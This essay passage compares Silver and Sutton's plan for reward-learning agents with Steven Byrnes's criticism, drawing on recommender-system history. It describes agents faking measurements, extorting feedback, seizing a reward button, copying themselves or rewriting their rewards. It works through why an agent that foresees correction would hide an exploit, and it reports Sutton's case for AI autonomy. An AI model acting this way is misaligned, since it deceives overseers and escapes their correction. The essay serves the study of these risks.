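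People will review fewer of a more capable agent's individual steps. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give humans fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. YouTube's staff discovered the fault in clicks as a measure by looking at one person's search for a boxing match. A similar record of an agent's work might cover months of actions, many taken for reasons the reader could not follow.

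An agent may also be able to alter a measurement at its source, whereas a feed can encourage someone to click but can't click for them. One of Byrnes's examples is a fitness agent that attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. The fitness agent in the first section earned 1 point per thousand steps, so it would earn 100 points if the shaker registered 100,000 steps. Raising the weight on sleep to 5 stopped the dawn walks, but it wouldn't stop the agent from using the shaker, because eight hours of sleep would earn only 40 points and the agent could earn those as well.

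Silver and Sutton point out that the physical world may slow the improvement of agents that learn from real outcomes. Drug trials take time, for example, and these agents can improve only as fast as results arrive. But an agent that falsifies a measurement doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

### Silver's answer

On a Google DeepMind podcast in April 2025, the host, Hannah Fry, pointed out to Silver that an agent told to minimize someone's resting heart rate could achieve a perfect score by reducing it to zero. Silver replied that the system would aim overall to support human well-being and would learn from people's signals of distress and happiness. He said a paperclip-making agent would switch to a different combination of measurements as soon as it began to upset people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.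 The paper also says that learning from experience will increase some safety risks and that alignment is not guaranteed.

The platforms' record shows two weaknesses in this answer. First, somebody has to decide, or the system has to learn, that a signal means distress. For years, Facebook's formula treated the angry reaction, a distress signal, as a reason to show people more of the same. Second, some faults cause no distress while they are happening. Viewers who gave flat-earth videos five stars were content, and so were many of the people ChatGPT flattered.

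### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents, rather than today's language models, will eventually be the most powerful AI. But he thinks Silver and Sutton's plan for the reward would produce agents that cooperate only as long as cooperating benefits them.

In Byrnes's interpretation of the two loops, the user presses a "good" or "bad" button. A small learning system uses the button presses to set the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as body mass index, profits or likes, and the main agent maximizes the weighted total. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent would behave dangerously under every setting of the weights, so a clever method for choosing among them would not help. He calls the range of options a "100-dimensional snake pit." He says that if the user's feedback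 instead counts as the agent's only real reward, the agent can gain by forcing people to give good feedback or by changing them so that they do.

Alternating between two bad rewards can work better than keeping either, so the snake pit alone doesn't show that the plan must fail. Suppose reward A improves a user's fitness by 3 points a month and reduces their sleep by 1, while reward B does the reverse. After a year of A, fitness is up 36 points and sleep is down 12, which might make the user ill. After six months of each, both are up 12. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about changing an incomplete objective at regular intervals uses the same idea. The result requires that someone can still change the reward and that no single period does irreversible harm.

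Byrnes's other main argument is that this condition will eventually fail. Developers now deal with bad rewards through what he calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train an agent, see what it does, turn it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. But he argues that an agent that is good at planning will anticipate being switched off and work around it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

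The change could be abrupt. Suppose an exploit earns an agent 10 points a day and behaving as the user intends earns 4. If the agent uses the exploit openly, the user notices after three days and stops it, so the agent earns 3 × 10 + 362 × 4 = 1,478 points in a year. If it gives up 2 points a day to keep the exploit hidden, it earns 365 × 8 = 2,920. An agent that can't foresee the correction uses the exploit openly, because 10 points a day is more than 8. Once an agent can foresee the correction, it hides the exploit instead, because doing so earns about twice as much over the year.

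Some plans also do damage before training can correct the agent. Agents of this kind usually choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which training updates after the results come in. Byrnes points out that the update comes too late if the plan is to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward. He also worries that developers will train away early warning signs, such as failed attempts at deception, without removing the cause, and then think they have solved the problem.

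If Byrnes is right, the platforms' history is too reassuring. No recommender system is known to have hidden a fault from the engineers who could correct it, so even Facebook's slowest repairs worked once the company decided to make them. But Byrnes bases his case on reasoning about algorithms and offers no experiment with an agent that plans to avoid correction. He also largely exempts today's language models, because they learn most of their behavior from human writing and pick up much of human decency with it. An agent trained without human data, as Huang and Lin describe Silver's, would lack that protection.

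### Replies to Byrnes

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and they argued there. Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton said that threatening AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether people were projecting their fears onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton, in their own paper, reason about algorithms to predict what future agents will be able to do, and that people can reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

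Sutton may also not want a reward that keeps agents under human direction. At a 2023 event, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Someone with that view would not necessarily consider it a failure if an agent escaped its users' correction.

Readers of Byrnes's essay raised more specific objections. One tried to make Silver's case, arguing that alignment is a real but ordinary engineering problem and that people will have time to work on it before agents can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. The platforms' record gives the reader's objection some support, since companies repaired most of the faults they acknowledged, but it includes no fault that had to be repaired on the first attempt.

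Another commenter argued that reward hacking would hold back dangerous agents by making them useless. If AI agents doing research learn to write papers that look good but contain no working ideas, progress will stop until someone fixes the rewards, and the same fix might help with alignment. Byrnes thinks companies can work around reward hacking without solving it. They could give a person a button that rewards the agent and tell them to press it only when they were sure they would not regret it. For instance, an agent asked to make a billion dollars would get its reward after the money had arrived and the owner had checked how it was earned.

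The commenter objected that human checking would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that checking a result is much easier than producing it, since anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry. But he accepts that the button works only until an agent can seize it. He also thinks the button would fail for alignment research, where experts can find a wrong answer persuasive.

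Delayed rewards would have prevented some of the platforms' faults. If viewers had rated a video a month later, fewer misleading thumbnails would have succeeded. But YouTube would have had far less data, and users who liked ChatGPT's flattery might still have liked it a month later. Byrnes's button protects people from results they come to regret, but not from faults they never recognize.

The commenter also objected that an agent that tried to extort good feedback would be clumsy at first and punished for it, so it would learn not to try. The commenter expected a different failure, in which the agent learns a complicated stand-in for the reward that breaks down in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compared the first argument to saying that a chess program that has learned not to lose its queen could never discover a queen sacrifice. Strong programs do discover queen sacrifices, because they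 can calculate what the loss leads to. Whether real-world agents could do the same depends on how safely they can explore. A chess program can lose millions of games while it learns, but people would probably shut down an agent after its first attempt at extortion.

### Five predictions

Both sides make testable predictions about agents. The first four came from the cases in earlier sections, so only new cases can test them.

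1. Faults that users enjoy will last longer, from release to repair, than faults that annoy them. This would be wrong if companies removed flattery and habit-forming behavior as quickly as needless questions, across a reasonable number of new cases.
2. When an agent can influence how a signal is measured, the rewarded measurement will improve faster than an independent one, and the gap will widen with training. Researchers could compare a fitness agent's tracker data with supervised fitness tests every three months. If the two kept pace as training continued, the prediction would fail.
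3. Companies that start by rewarding rare but faithful outcomes will shift the weight to frequent proxies. Published reward formulas that still gave most of the weight to exam results or completed purchases after several revisions would count against this.
4. Agents that users pay for will develop about as many reward faults as agents funded by advertising, but their makers will repair the faults sooner. If the paid agents had far fewer faults to begin with, advertising was probably a main cause of the platforms' trouble, and the third premise of the argument would be in doubt.
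5. More capable agents will hide exploits more often when they can foresee a correction. In a closed test environment, researchers could plant the same exploit for weaker and stronger agents trained in the same way, and tell half of each group that a reviewer will change the reward if the exploit comes to light. If concealment did not increase with capability, Byrnes's account of why repair will stop working would lose support.

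Commercial success can't show whether Byrnes or Silver is right. Byrnes expects impressive demonstrations and growing profits for quite a while, right up until agents can plan around repair, and Silver and Sutton's view predicts the same for that period. The concealment test could distinguish the two views earlier, but a reassuring result would apply only to agents about as capable as the ones tested, since Byrnes expects the change to come suddenly.
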